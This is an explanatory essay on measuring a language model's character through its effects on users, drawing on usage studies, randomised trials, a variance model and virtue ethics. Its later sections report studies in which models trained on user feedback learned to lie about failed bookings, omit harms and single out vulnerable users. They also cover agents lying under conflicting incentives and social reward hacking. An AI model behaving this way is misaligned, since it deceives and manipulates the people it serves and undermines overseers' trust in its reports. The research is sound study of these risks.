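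The researchers therefore also looked for signs that the potential had been realized. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and sometimes acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, they seemed to have acted against their own values, typically by sending a message Claude had written, which they later regretted ("it wasn't me"). The study found no such cases for value judgements.

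Sharma and colleagues consider these rates a lower bound, since someone who regrets sending a message may never go back and tell Claude. That is plausible, but the rates could also overstate how often Claude caused harm, because a user who writes "you've opened my eyes" might have reached the same conclusion without Claude.

Users' ratings were no better at identifying the problem than they were in the trials. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential received more approval than average on all three scales. Approval fell below average where users had acted on Claude's words or judgements and showed signs of regret. It stayed above average where users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

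### What the model did and who came to it

Two of the three severe ratings mainly describe the user, which is a problem for someone assessing Claude's character. A person who asks Claude to decide everything counts towards the rate for actions even if Claude would help anyone in the same way. In most of the worrying conversations, users asked for the verdict or the script themselves, and Claude supplied it instead of helping them think it through.

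The model and its users are just as hard to separate when a rate changes. Among the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models may not explain the rise, because signs of vulnerability among users increased over the same period. More people in difficulty may have started using Claude, or existing users may have become more willing to confide in it. As models made fewer basic mistakes, complaints about those mistakes may also have become a smaller share of the feedback.

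A model's overall rate of harmful responses can mislead because it depends on who uses the model. Suppose a model gives harmful validation to 10% of vulnerable users and 1% of everyone else. If vulnerable people make up 5% of its users, the overall rate is 1.45%. If their share grows to 20%, the rate almost doubles to 2.8%, even though the model hasn't changed.

The same problem affects comparisons between companies. About 8% of Claude conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software. A chatbot popular with programmers would look safer than one popular with lonely people, even if both ran on the same model.

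Logs are further biased when users choose which ones to publish. *Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) used software to estimate the emotions in more than 30,000 screenshots of conversations with companion chatbots such as Replika, collected from Reddit. It found that the chatbots closely mirrored their users' feelings. Such mirroring helps build trust and intimacy between people, so it could explain why some users become attached to chatbots.

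The screenshots can't show whether it does. They typically contain about five messages, and people post the exchanges they find touching, funny or shocking, so a chatbot's ordinary replies are probably underrepresented. Users of these forums also tend to be active in mental health forums, so any loneliness may have begun before they used the chatbot. A chatbot that answers sadness with sadness may deepen it or relieve it, and nobody can tell which without knowing how the person felt later.

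A company could solve much of this by randomly assigning users to different versions of a model and comparing their logs. Anthropic lists randomised trials as a next step in its research, along with interviews and studies that follow users across several conversations. The interviews and follow-up studies matter because logs, even from a randomised trial, don't show what Maria does after she closes the app.

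## Separating the model's share of an effect from the user's and the topic's

Suppose a trial finds that people who discussed a quarrel with one chatbot came away more sure of themselves than those who used another. The chatbot may have this effect on everyone, only on some people, or only when the topic is a quarrel. An assessor has to show that the effect recurs with other users, on other topics and on other days before calling it a trait of the model.

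### The social relations model

The social relations model, the method behind the business-school study of affective presence, can separate these possibilities. It treats the feeling that person *i* reports after meeting person *j* as a sum:

$$Y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + p_j + r_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

Here μ is the average feeling across all meetings, the actor effect *a* is person *i*'s trait affect, and the partner effect *p* is person *j*'s affective presence. The relationship effect *r* is specific to that pair, and *e* is error. In the speed-dating experiment by Berrios and colleagues, actor effects accounted for 30% of the variance in positive feelings, partner effects for 15%, relationship effects for 5% and error for 50%.

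The 5% estimate for the relationship's share is probably too low. Each couple had only one date, so the researchers could separate the relationship's effect from error only by using what the two people's ratings had in common. If one person was charmed and the other wasn't, the charmed person's reaction counted as error.

For language models, the partner becomes the model, and the topic needs a place of its own:

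$$Y_{mut} = \mu + M_m + U_u + T_t + (MT)_{mt} + \varepsilon_{mut}$$

After someone talks to model *m* about a disagreement, *Y* could be how sure they are, on a 100-point scale, that they were in the right.

- μ is the average over all models, users and topics.
- *M* is the model's effect, meaning how much surer than average it leaves people across users and topics. This is the candidate for a trait.
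- *U* is the user's own level. Some people are sure of themselves whatever they talk to.
- *T* is the topic's effect. People may be surer about a noisy neighbour than about a sister.
- *MT* is the model-by-topic effect. A model might flatter people about their families but not about their tax returns.
- ε is the remainder, which includes the user's mood that day and the randomness in the model's replies.

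*M* measures each model's effect relative to the other models. The assessor can also include a group that talks to no model, treating it as one more "model" in the equation, to see whether a given chatbot leaves people surer than they would be without a chatbot.

The analysis has no model-by-user term, which would capture a model's particular effect on a particular user, although the same flattery may well reassure one person and annoy another. Suppose Maria is 20 points surer than average after talking to model A. She may be like that after any conversation, A in particular may have this effect on her, or she may have been in a stubborn mood. If she also talks to model B and is no surer than average afterward, the first explanation looks less likely. To rule out the mood as well, she would have to talk to each model more than once.

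Such complete data are easier to get from models than from people. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how concrete or how morally loaded a word is. Every model rated every word five times, so the researchers could separate a model's consistent response to a particular word from noise. This model-by-word effect explained 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for how strongly it suggests a gender.

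People are harder to test this way, because Maria can't discuss the same quarrel with a second model as though the first conversation had never happened. She would have to bring a different quarrel to each model, in random order, and the sample would have to be large enough for the differences between quarrels to average out.

### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the variances on the 100-point scale are as follows.

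| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 4 | 2% |
| User | 60 | 30% |
| Topic | 10 | 5% |
| Model-by-topic | 8 | 4% |
| Remainder | 118 | 59% |

The model's 2% share of the variance corresponds to a standard deviation of √4, or 2 points, so two models picked at random would differ by a little over 2 points on average. A difference of that size would hardly matter to Maria, but it might matter across millions of users.

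Each user talks to one model about one topic, and all the models face the same topics. The reliability of a model's average is the proportion of the variance between models' averages that comes from real differences between the models:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma^2_M}{\sigma^2_M + \dfrac{\sigma^2_U + \sigma^2_\varepsilon}{n_{\text{users}}} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{MT}}{n_{\text{topics}}}}$$

The topic variance of 10 drops out, since a hard topic is equally hard for every model. User and remainder add up to 178, so with 200 users per model and 10 topics the reliability is:

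$$\frac{4}{4 + 178/200 + 8/10} = \frac{4}{5.69} \approx .70$$

With only two topics, the last term grows from 0.8 to 4 and the reliability falls to .45. Ten times as many users would raise it only to .49, and no number of users could raise it above .50, because every added user would discuss one of the same two topics.

| Users per model | 2 topics | 10 topics | 50 topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | .35 | .48 | .52 |
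| 200 | .45 | .70 | .79 |
| 2,000 | .49 | .82 | .94 |

Adding topics can therefore matter more than adding users, and it is usually easier, since the same 200 people can be spread over ten topics instead of two. But with 50 users per model and ten topics, quadrupling the users helps far more than quintupling the topics. An assessor should compare the two error terms, 178/*n* for users and 8/*n* for topics, and reduce the larger one. The topics also have to be as varied as the situations the claim about the model covers, since ten quarrels between siblings are closer to one topic than to ten.

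Even with a reliability of .70, the standard error of the difference between two models would be about 1.8 points. Only models differing by more than about 3.7 points could be clearly told apart, and most pairs would be closer than that.

If the assessor cares only about family quarrels, the model-by-topic effect is part of what they want to measure. A trial with 200 conversations per model on that one topic then has a reliability of 12/(12 + 0.89), or .93, though the same trial can be a poor measure of a general trait.

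Kriegmair and Wulff call a model's overall tendency to rate words high or low a bias. They reserve "individuality" for its reactions to particular words, because they think personality consists in how someone responds to particular situations. On that view, a model that reliably flatters people about their families and criticises their code has a distinct character even if the two tendencies cancel out in *M*. This seems right as a description, but a pattern of reactions to old topics helps someone choose a model for a new purpose only if it predicts reactions to new topics. In their word ratings, a model's quirks on 13 of the scales helped predict its quirks on the 14th. They leave open whether those quirks predict anything a model does in use.

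### Topic and model effects in a real trial

In a four-week trial, Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people both a version of the model and a topic, either personal matters or UK policy, which allows a rough comparison of the model's effect with the topic's. The table gives differences on 100-point scales.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding | Personal minus political topics |
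|---|---|---|
| Relying on the model | +2.71 | +8.61 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 | +6.66 |
| Intending to seek AI companionship | +5.83 | +7.50 |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.34 | +3.52 |
| Seeing it as a friend rather than a tool | +14.48 | +5.72 |
| How engaging it was | +7.40 | +0.55 (not significant) |
| How helpful it was | +0.22 (not significant) | −4.34 |

Whether the topic or the model matters more depends on the outcome. Two equally common conditions that differ by *d* points contribute a variance of *d*²/4. For reliance, that is about 18.5 for the topic and 1.8 for the model, so the topic contributes about ten times as much. For seeing the AI as a friend, the model contributes about six times as much as the topic. As with conversation logs, an assessor who compared reliance between two chatbots' users could mistake a difference in topics for a difference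 in the chatbots' character.

Some of the 8.61-point effect of topic on reliance may come from the wording of a question and from the model's instructions. One of the two questions used to measure reliance was whether people wished they could talk to the AI "about problems or decisions" between sessions, which suits someone who has been discussing a career or a marriage better than someone who has been debating policy. The model also had different instructions in the political conversations, where it argued for the proposal.

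The size of the model effect also depends on how warm and how cold the researchers chose to make the extreme versions. Commercial models may differ less in relationship-seeking than those versions do, but they also differ in many other ways.

A model-by-topic effect would make a trait work differently in personal conversations than in others. Kirk and colleagues' figures allow a rough check for one outcome, in which people came to want the AI more while liking it less. Personal topics raised the risk of this pattern by about 4.3 percentage points, as much as relationship-seeking did. If the two effects simply add up, people exposed to both should have a risk about 8.7 points higher. The actual increase was about 9 points, so there is no sign of an interaction. But this is a single outcome with wide margins of error, and two broad groups of topics are too few to show how a trait's effect varies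 from topic to topic.

Many experiments have only one topic. In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) had people find an embassy on a city map with help from either a friendly or a curt version of the same chatbot. People who got the friendly version were more satisfied and tended to succeed more often, perhaps because it also repeated its directions when they seemed confused. But a third group, given written step-by-step directions instead of a chatbot, did best. The experiment can't show whether friendliness would help someone choose a pension or think over a quarrel, and adding more participants to the same task wouldn't change that.

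### How few trials compare deployed models

To estimate the variances in the equation, researchers would need people to talk to several deployed models with no hidden instructions, on many topics, and then answer the same questions. The best-known trials had other purposes. Most compared altered versions of one chatbot, tested a single product or let participants pick their own. Hackenburg and colleagues compared commercial models, but told all of them to persuade. Researchers can't use any of these trials to estimate the model's share across the products people use, as those products normally behave.

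In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), participants used an assigned AI for ten minutes a day over several weeks for social and emotional conversations. The survey covered attachment to the AI, reliance on it for important decisions and time lost with friends and family. A study of a model's character could build on this design by randomly assigning each participant one of several models, with enough people using each, and deliberately varying the topics.

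In the invented example, five models with 200 users each would require 1,000 people, about half as many as Kirk and colleagues recruited. Such a trial could compare those five models, but we would learn little from it about how much models differ in general. The standard error of a variance estimated from *k* models is at least √(2/(*k* − 1)) times the variance, or about 70% of the variance for five models and 20% for 50.

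### Whether a model's tendencies carry over

There is much more evidence on behaviour, and it gives some idea of what to expect. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. They analysed a sample of 27,803 from 345,667 public records of agents at work. The sample covered 80 models, 12 kinds of task and 50 harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). Their statistical model resembles the equation above, but it has a term for the harness instead of the user.

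They measured 318 features of each record, such as how often the agent stated a plan or wrote "we" and "please", and put them through three checks:

1. Did a model show the feature to a similar degree in different runs of the same kind of task? 179 features passed.
2. Did the differences between models persist from one kind of task to another? 118 of the 179 passed.
3. Did the feature tell models apart? 79 of the 118 passed.

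So a third of what models did consistently within one kind of task didn't carry over to others. The checks were also fairly lenient. The second required an average correlation of only .3 between tasks, and the third required the model to account for only 10% of the variation that remained after adjusting for task and harness. Some tendencies do recur across tasks, but an assessor who has seen one in a single setting shouldn't assume it will appear in others. The features that passed the checks were grouped into six factors, which were almost unrelated to the models' Big Five self-reports (average absolute correlation of .11).

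Conversations show a similar mixture. *Values in the Wild* had found that the values Claude expresses depend on the context. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) compared three Claude models in 309,815 conversations about subjective questions, adjusting for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed. On a scale from deference to caution, Sonnet 4.6 was 0.14 standard deviations towards deference, Opus 4.6 was 0.09 towards deference and Opus 4.7 was 0.24 towards caution. Those positions imply the model accounts for about 3% of the variance, close to the 2% in the invented example.

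These are shares of what Claude writes. Claude's share of what users believe or feel afterwards is probably smaller, because users also differ from one another, but Anthropic did not measure effects on users. Anthropic found that Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. Two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might therefore come away with different ideas of how good it is. A trial run only in English would miss this, just as one run only in Britain would miss differences between countries in how people respond.

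Training may be one reason tendencies stay narrow. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for Anthropic's interpretability team in December 2026, Lindsey reported that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a similarly disappointing result. Between a model's initial training and its training as an assistant, the researchers trained it on documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. The kind of document made little difference in realistic tests of chat and of agents.

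Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs improved behaviour even in tests that looked nothing like the training material, whereas demonstrations of good behaviour were often not enough by themselves. Whether a trained trait generalises therefore has to be tested case by case, including on topics far from those the developer trained on. A model that learned candour from examples about family quarrels could pass every test on that subject and still flatter people about their business plans.

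### System prompts, memory and updates

How the model behaves with Maria also depends on things outside the model. A company that builds a product on a model usually gives it a system prompt, standing instructions that users don't see. Users can often talk a model out of a character written into its system prompt. In Kirk and colleagues' tests with simulated users, models given a character this way shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking. Some of the variation between conversations will therefore come from users who change the character.

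An assessor can treat the system prompt like the topic, testing each model under several prompts and averaging the results. Averaging doesn't remove the influence of a setting that stays the same throughout the trial. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes this distinction for automated evaluations. Error from sampled items and prompt wordings shrinks as the sample grows, but the influence of a fixed choice, such as how much randomness the model uses, shrinks only if researchers repeat the evaluation with other choices. If they don't, they should report how much the result depends on that choice.

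Memory is one such choice, and it had little effect on people in Kirk and colleagues' trial, though they clearly noticed it. They rated models with memory at 83.6 points for seeming to remember earlier conversations, against 33.0 for models without it. Memory moved people 2.98 points towards seeing the AI as a friend and had no detectable effect on how engaging they found it or on their health. Perhaps relationship-seeking already gives an impression of being known, since even without memory, people felt that the relationship-seeking versions remembered more about them, by 13.2 points. Four weeks of short conversations may also be too little for memory to matter much.

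Updating a model can change its behavior more than switching to another current model. On Anthropic's scale from deference to caution, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were 0.33 standard deviations apart, while Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 were 0.05 apart. Among Zhao and colleagues' agents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of the two models that most often wrote as if working alongside the reader, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among those that did so least. Across all 80 models, newer ones tended to write this way less (correlation −.68).

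Other tendencies persist across updates. Nearly every OpenAI model in that study stated its plans less often than average, which suggests that the tendency comes more from the developer's training than from any single model. An effect on users that persisted through several releases should be interpreted the same way. To check whether an effect persists, an assessor would have to repeat the trial with each new version, on the same topics and with new users.

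## Deciding what an effect says about character

Suppose that, across hundreds of users, dozens of topics and two successive versions of a model, people who discuss a disagreement with it end up less willing to apologise than people who don't, and the checks described so far confirm that the model causes this. Someone could still deny that the effect shows bad character, just as one can deny that a tactless friend is a bad person. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether good character consists in the effects people have or in their motives, and anyone assessing a model's character has to take a position on this.

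### Character as the good it does

Julia Driver, in *Uneasy Virtue* (2001), argues that a virtue is simply a character trait that regularly does more good than harm. One of Driver's examples is modesty, which can rest on a mistake because modest people may underrate their accomplishments. This is a problem for the view that virtue requires practical wisdom. Hartman and Bronson, in *Consequentialism and Virtue*, discuss another of Driver's examples, Huckleberry Finn, who helps the runaway slave Jim out of sympathy while believing this is wrong.

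If Driver is right, a model that regularly leaves people better off has a good character, and nobody has to decide whether it has intentions. Many people seem to think about virtue in roughly this way. Hartman and Bronson cite experiments in which people without training in philosophy cared more about whether a trait does good than about the intentions behind it.

The definition leaves open some choices that resemble those in designing a trial. If virtue depended on the total good a trait does, wit could be a better virtue than justice just because people have more occasions for it. By the same logic, a chatbot with a billion users would have a better character than a kinder one with a thousand. Hartman and Bronson therefore favour judging a trait by the average good it does each time someone acts on it.

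Whether an effect counts as good or bad also depends on what it is compared with. The philosopher Ben Bradley imagines Horribleland, where disasters and monsters are so common that even the best trait can't produce more good than bad. Compassion would fail Driver's test there, so Bradley would compare each trait with its alternatives. Hartman and Bronson reply that preventing harm already counts as doing good. A model that mostly talks to people in crisis raises the same problem. If its users' distress rises by 5 points in a week, the model looks harmful, but if distress rises by 12 points among similar people without the model, it has kept its users' distress 7 points lower than it would have been.

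### Character as motive

Hurka (2010), in *Right Act, Virtuous Motive*, treats virtue as a matter of attitudes. It is virtuous to want good things, such as another person's happiness, for their own sake, and vicious to enjoy someone's pain. A person's virtue therefore may not match the results of their actions. A prosecutor who acts from personal malice may still convict a dangerous criminal, and one who wants to protect the public and has good evidence may convict an innocent person.

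Hurka doesn't excuse every honest mistake. People who care about others also want to find out what is good or bad for them, so a prosecutor who overlooks readily available evidence has less than ideal motives. By the same reasoning, a model that judges Maria's quarrel without asking what her sister said has a fault, even if it is trying to help.

Zagzebski (2000) holds in *Responses* that virtue requires both a good motive and success. Someone who means to be kind but is so inept that they keep hurting people's feelings lacks the virtue of kindness.

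Leaving out motives can greatly change a judgement of character, as Driver's own thought experiment shows. *Utilitarian Moral Virtue, Admiration, and Luck* (Hartman, 2015) retells it. A species called the Mutors live twice as long if someone beats them when they are exactly 5.57 years old, and a few adults intensely want to beat children of that age, purely because they enjoy it. On Driver's account this desire is a virtue. Driver agrees that it doesn't seem like one, but suggests that our intuitions are unreliable here because such traits nearly always do harm in our world. Driver also compares the beaters to a doctor who vaccinates children skilfully but only for the money, and whom parents would choose anyway.

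Hartman answers that this proves only that the trait is useful. Someone might smell so pleasant that tensions ease whenever they enter a room, and even Driver doesn't call that a moral virtue. Like the parents, a buyer choosing a chatbot may need only a useful trait, but a developer who wants to call the model honest or kind needs to show more than usefulness.

### Luck in the results

Anyone who judges by results also has to deal with luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) starts from the Control Principle, the idea that we can fairly judge people only for what depends on factors under their control. Yet if two drivers forget to have their brakes checked and only one finds a child in the road, most of us blame that driver more.

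A model's effects depend on luck because they depend on whom it talks to. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that AI agents lied about equally often whatever the initial level of trust, but that trust strongly affected whether the lies succeeded. Two equally deceptive models could therefore have very different effects if one model's users were more trusting.

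Averaging over many conversations reduces the effect of luck in any one of them, but not the effect of luck that all of a model's users share. Hartman and Bronson describe Lucky, a malicious man who sneezes whenever he tries to insult someone and whose bullets always hit plump birds. Driver can't call his malice a vice, because it never does harm. Hartman and Bronson would also count what a trait would do in slightly different circumstances. Driver objects that these possibilities have little practical significance, but this objection is weak for models, because a tester can create the circumstances by recruiting more trusting users or choosing harder topics.

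The Control Principle holds that we can be morally assessed only for what is under our control. It applies most naturally to blame, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes from judgements of character. A model can be dishonest even though it didn't choose its training, and an assessor who wants to predict how it will treat users doesn't need to decide whether it deserves blame.

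### Four invented models

Four hypothetical models, each of which has discussed family quarrels with thousands of people, show where the views differ. The honest models try to help people, while the manipulative ones try to keep them talking. Here, "try" describes only what a model's conduct consistently promotes, since nobody can observe a motive directly.

| Model | Conduct | Usual result | Driver | Hurka | Zagzebski |
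|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Honest: asks for the other side and says who was at fault | People make up and feel better | Virtue | Virtue | Virtue |
| B | Honest: does the same, but bluntly | People feel attacked and avoid their families | Vice | Virtue, if the mistake is innocent | Not a virtue |
| C | Manipulative: invents deadlines for making up and asks for daily reports | People make up and feel better | Virtue | Vice | Not a virtue |
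| D | Manipulative: flatters the user and runs down the relative | People fall out for good | Vice | Vice | Not a virtue |

The verdicts on A and D hardly differ, so the choice of theory matters only for B and C. C's past results are a poor guide to how it will treat the next person. Its users do well because reporting on a reconciliation happens to keep them talking. If users talked longest when complaining about their relatives, C would encourage the complaints. *What Does Virtue Have to Do with Consequences?* describes a similar person, Jane, who pursues her interests whether or not this harms others. If her interests always happen to match everyone else's, she does no harm, but she is still callous. Driver's account leads to the same verdict on C once we count what C would do in slightly different circumstances.

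B's problem shows in its results. A reader of the transcripts might prefer B to A for its directness and never learn that B's users stopped calling home. The same essay describes someone whose compassion leads them to give money to a sister with an addiction, which feeds the addiction. A good motive isn't enough to make that a trait worth encouraging. Zagzebski's view seems the most useful here, because it lets an assessor call B honest and also say that it lacks kindness.

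A model can also pursue a good aim by manipulative means. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) uses the same manipulative instructions with either a harmful hidden aim or a beneficial one, such as promoting the user's autonomy. In the beneficial case, Hurka could credit the aim and Driver the result, but a user who discovered that the model had been secretly steering them might reasonably object. An assessor therefore has to record the means separately from the aim and the result.

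### When the same conduct helps one person and harms another

Bradley points out that honesty may do good in general but harm in a diplomat's work. He would call the diplomat's honesty a virtue in one sense and a vice in another. Hartman and Bronson think it is simpler either to let the general benefit outweigh the harm or to treat diplomacy as a separate context with its own virtues.

A trial can report a model's average effect on users or its effect on each group of users. Suppose frank replies raise wellbeing by 5 points for 80% of users and lower it by 15 for the rest. The average effect is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 15, or +1 point, which hides a serious harm to a fifth of the users. Whether that harm reflects on the model's character depends on whether the model could have foreseen it. If those users had told the model they were struggling and it was just as blunt with them, it is insensitive.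 If nothing in their messages distinguished them from other users, the harm is closer to bad luck.

### Three standards for a good change

Someone also has to decide which changes count as good. There are at least three plausible standards, and each needs a different measurement.

| A change is good if | How to measure it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The resulting belief is more accurate | Score people's confidence against the truth | Doesn't apply to moods, values or most quarrels |
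| The user would endorse it if fully informed | Explain what the model did and what changed, then ask | The answer depends on when and how one asks |
| The user's welfare improves | Give wellbeing questionnaires weeks later | A comforting falsehood can pass |

Accuracy is the easiest standard to defend when the question has a factual answer, as when a model talks someone out of a conspiracy theory. Welfare covers more cases, but it is hard to know when to judge it. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a user who keeps asking about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a fine answer once, but repeated over weeks it can keep the person from looking honestly at the situation.

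Endorsement respects the user's own values, but the model may have changed those values. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that people partly construct their preferences through interaction, including interaction with AI. They cite research showing that people often come to value an option more after choosing it. If a model persuades Maria to cut off her sister, she may approve of the decision partly because she made it. Kanwal and Tran therefore want endorsement to be combined with good epistemic grounds and limits on manipulation. A trial could also describe the change to members of the control group, whose preferences the model hasn't altered, and ask whether they would want it.

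The standards can conflict. In another version of Maria's story, her sister has died, and Maria asks the model whether she visited often enough during the illness. The messages she pastes in show that she cancelled most of her visits. If the model gently tells her so, her belief becomes more accurate, but she feels guilty for a year about something she can no longer repair. When asked later, she says she would still rather know. The reply meets the standards of accuracy and endorsement but fails on welfare. A comforting lie would have met the welfare standard and failed the other two. Someone else in her position might say the model should have consoled them without mentioning the cancelled visits, and then only accuracy would favour the candid reply.

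No measurement can resolve that conflict, but an assessor can choose the main standard before seeing the results and also report the results under the others. Accuracy should come first for claims about honesty. Welfare is more relevant to claims about kindness, and checking for endorsement helps catch changes that make people happier in ways they would reject.

The assessor is still imposing values on users. Anderson and colleagues face the same objection to their proposal that companies offer an optional mode trained for long-term wellbeing. They would let users choose whether the model acts as a concierge, a collaborator or a coach, have it explain any pushback, and let users overrule it. They concede that defaults and labels would still steer people. An assessor could similarly ask participants at the start what they want from the conversation and score the outcome against that goal too.

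### Socioaffective alignment

AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want or ought to want, usually treats human goals as fixed. But an AI that people regard as a companion can change both what they want and how they judge what they get. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, a conceptual paper that preceded the four-week trial of relationship-seeking. They define a well-behaved AI as one that serves people's goals while taking account of how people and the AI influence each other, which they call socioaffective alignment.

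The paper connects three dilemmas to basic psychological needs:

- Competence: should the AI give people what they want now, or challenge them for the sake of their later selves?
- Autonomy: how can people's choices remain their own when the AI keeps shaping their preferences?
- Relatedness: how should people balance an AI's company against their need for other people?

Maria's evening conversations raise all three. The model can soothe or challenge her, she may gradually adopt its view of the quarrel, and she could spend the time with her sister instead. The framework helps an assessor decide what to look for, but not how to score it. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that legitimate changes in preference are still hard to distinguish from undue influence. They favour helping users recognise patterns in the relationship that they wouldn't endorse on reflection, which is close to the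 standard of informed endorsement.

They also warn of social reward hacking. In reward hacking, an AI earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it has more to clean up. In social reward hacking, the AI uses emotional cues to get good ratings or longer conversations at the expense of the user's wellbeing.

### Training a model on its effects

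A developer who can measure a model's effects on people will be tempted to train on them, but this rewards the model for influencing people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed how this can go wrong. They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B, a small model, on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The simulation made the experience pleasant, so users who went ahead gave higher ratings afterwards, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks.

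In another setting, a booking tool failed and users gave bad ratings when they heard about the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask users whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. The second tactic would make almost any measure of satisfaction less reliable, because it is often easier to get people to want less than to give them what they want.

When only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them and treated the others normally. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no clear increase in either. Williams and colleagues call the smoking scenario unrealistic, but the 2% result suggests a model could learn such behaviour from a small group of real users.

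Training a model on people's decisions instead of their ratings may not prevent harmful behavior. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two small models on the choices of simulated customers, voters and social media users. Harmful content increased in nine of ten comparisons, despite instructions to stay truthful. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3 8B won 57.5% of its contests for engagement against the untrained model, but the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. In the exception, Llama 3.1 8B became more engaging while its disinformation declined, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

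These experiments rewarded approval, purchases, votes and engagement, none of which is the same as wellbeing. A measure taken weeks later would be harder to exploit. Anderson and colleagues would use such follow-ups for evaluation and, once validated, for training, with explicit limits on manipulation and unjustified agreement. An assessor would be safer keeping at least one outcome measure out of training. If the trained measure improves and the other doesn't, the model has probably learned to raise its score without helping people more. Checking its conduct as well would expose a model that had learned to improve both measures by deceiving people.

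### Harms to people outside the conversation

Maria may be happier after cutting off her sister, and the model has done well by every measure taken from her. Anderson and colleagues argue that training for individual satisfaction leaves harms to other people and damage to a society's shared facts mostly invisible, but they do not measure either.

Driver's account would count the sister's loss as fully as Maria's gain, so the difficulty lies in measuring both. A trial could recruit pairs of siblings, randomly assign a model to one member of each pair and, with consent, question both. If Maria gained 4 points of wellbeing and her sister lost 6, the pair would be 2 points worse off. For effects that spread further, researchers could randomly assign whole workplaces or student residences and survey everyone in them, including those who never used the model. Such trials need many groups, because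 people in the same group resemble one another. They would still miss harm to strangers or to public debate.

### Why one kind of evidence isn't enough

Models B and C show why an assessor needs evidence of both the means a model uses and what those means do to people. Evidence of one can't replace evidence of the other, since in Google DeepMind's trial manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict changes in belief. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* reports that one kind of training made models' lies more successful without clearly making them more frequent, a change that an audit would have missed if it only counted lies. That result comes from a few open models and a modest number of conversations.

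The assessment should also treat the model's descriptions of itself as one of the ways it affects people. If it tells Maria that it is impartial, she may trust it more, which can make her more likely to believe a falsehood. In the quarrel experiments, flattery had a larger effect on people who considered the adviser objective. A trial could test this by having the model describe itself as impartial to a randomly chosen half of the participants and then give everyone the same advice. If the advice influenced that half more, the self-description would be contributing to the model's influence.

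A model's private reasoning is no safer a guide to its character. When Williams and colleagues gave their trained models a hidden space to reason in, the models sometimes planned manipulation there, but more often they justified whatever the training had rewarded. An assessor who took that reasoning as sincere could conclude that a harmful model meant well.

### The case for putting conduct first

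*What Does Virtue Have to Do with Consequences?* makes the most persuasive case against starting with effects. It accepts that effects matter but gives them a different role from motives. Consequences help a society decide which conduct to encourage, such as honesty in grocers, but whether a particular grocer is virtuous depends on why that grocer is honest. Applied to models, this would mean using trials to find out which behaviours harm people, then judging each model by whether it behaves in those ways.

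Testing conduct also counts failed attempts. If a model lies to Maria about what her sister probably meant and Maria doesn't believe it, there may be no effect to measure, but the lie is still strong evidence of how the model will treat the next person. The essay makes the same point with a devil who keeps trying to hurt a woman named Sarah. Nobody would call him kind, even though God turns every attempt to her benefit.

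However, an assessor can start with conduct only if they already know which conduct does harm. Nobody would have put B's bluntness on a list of harmful conduct before seeing its effect on people. New models will also have habits that no earlier trial covered, and familiar habits may become more or less harmful as people get used to them. Someone would therefore have to keep running trials with real users to update the list.
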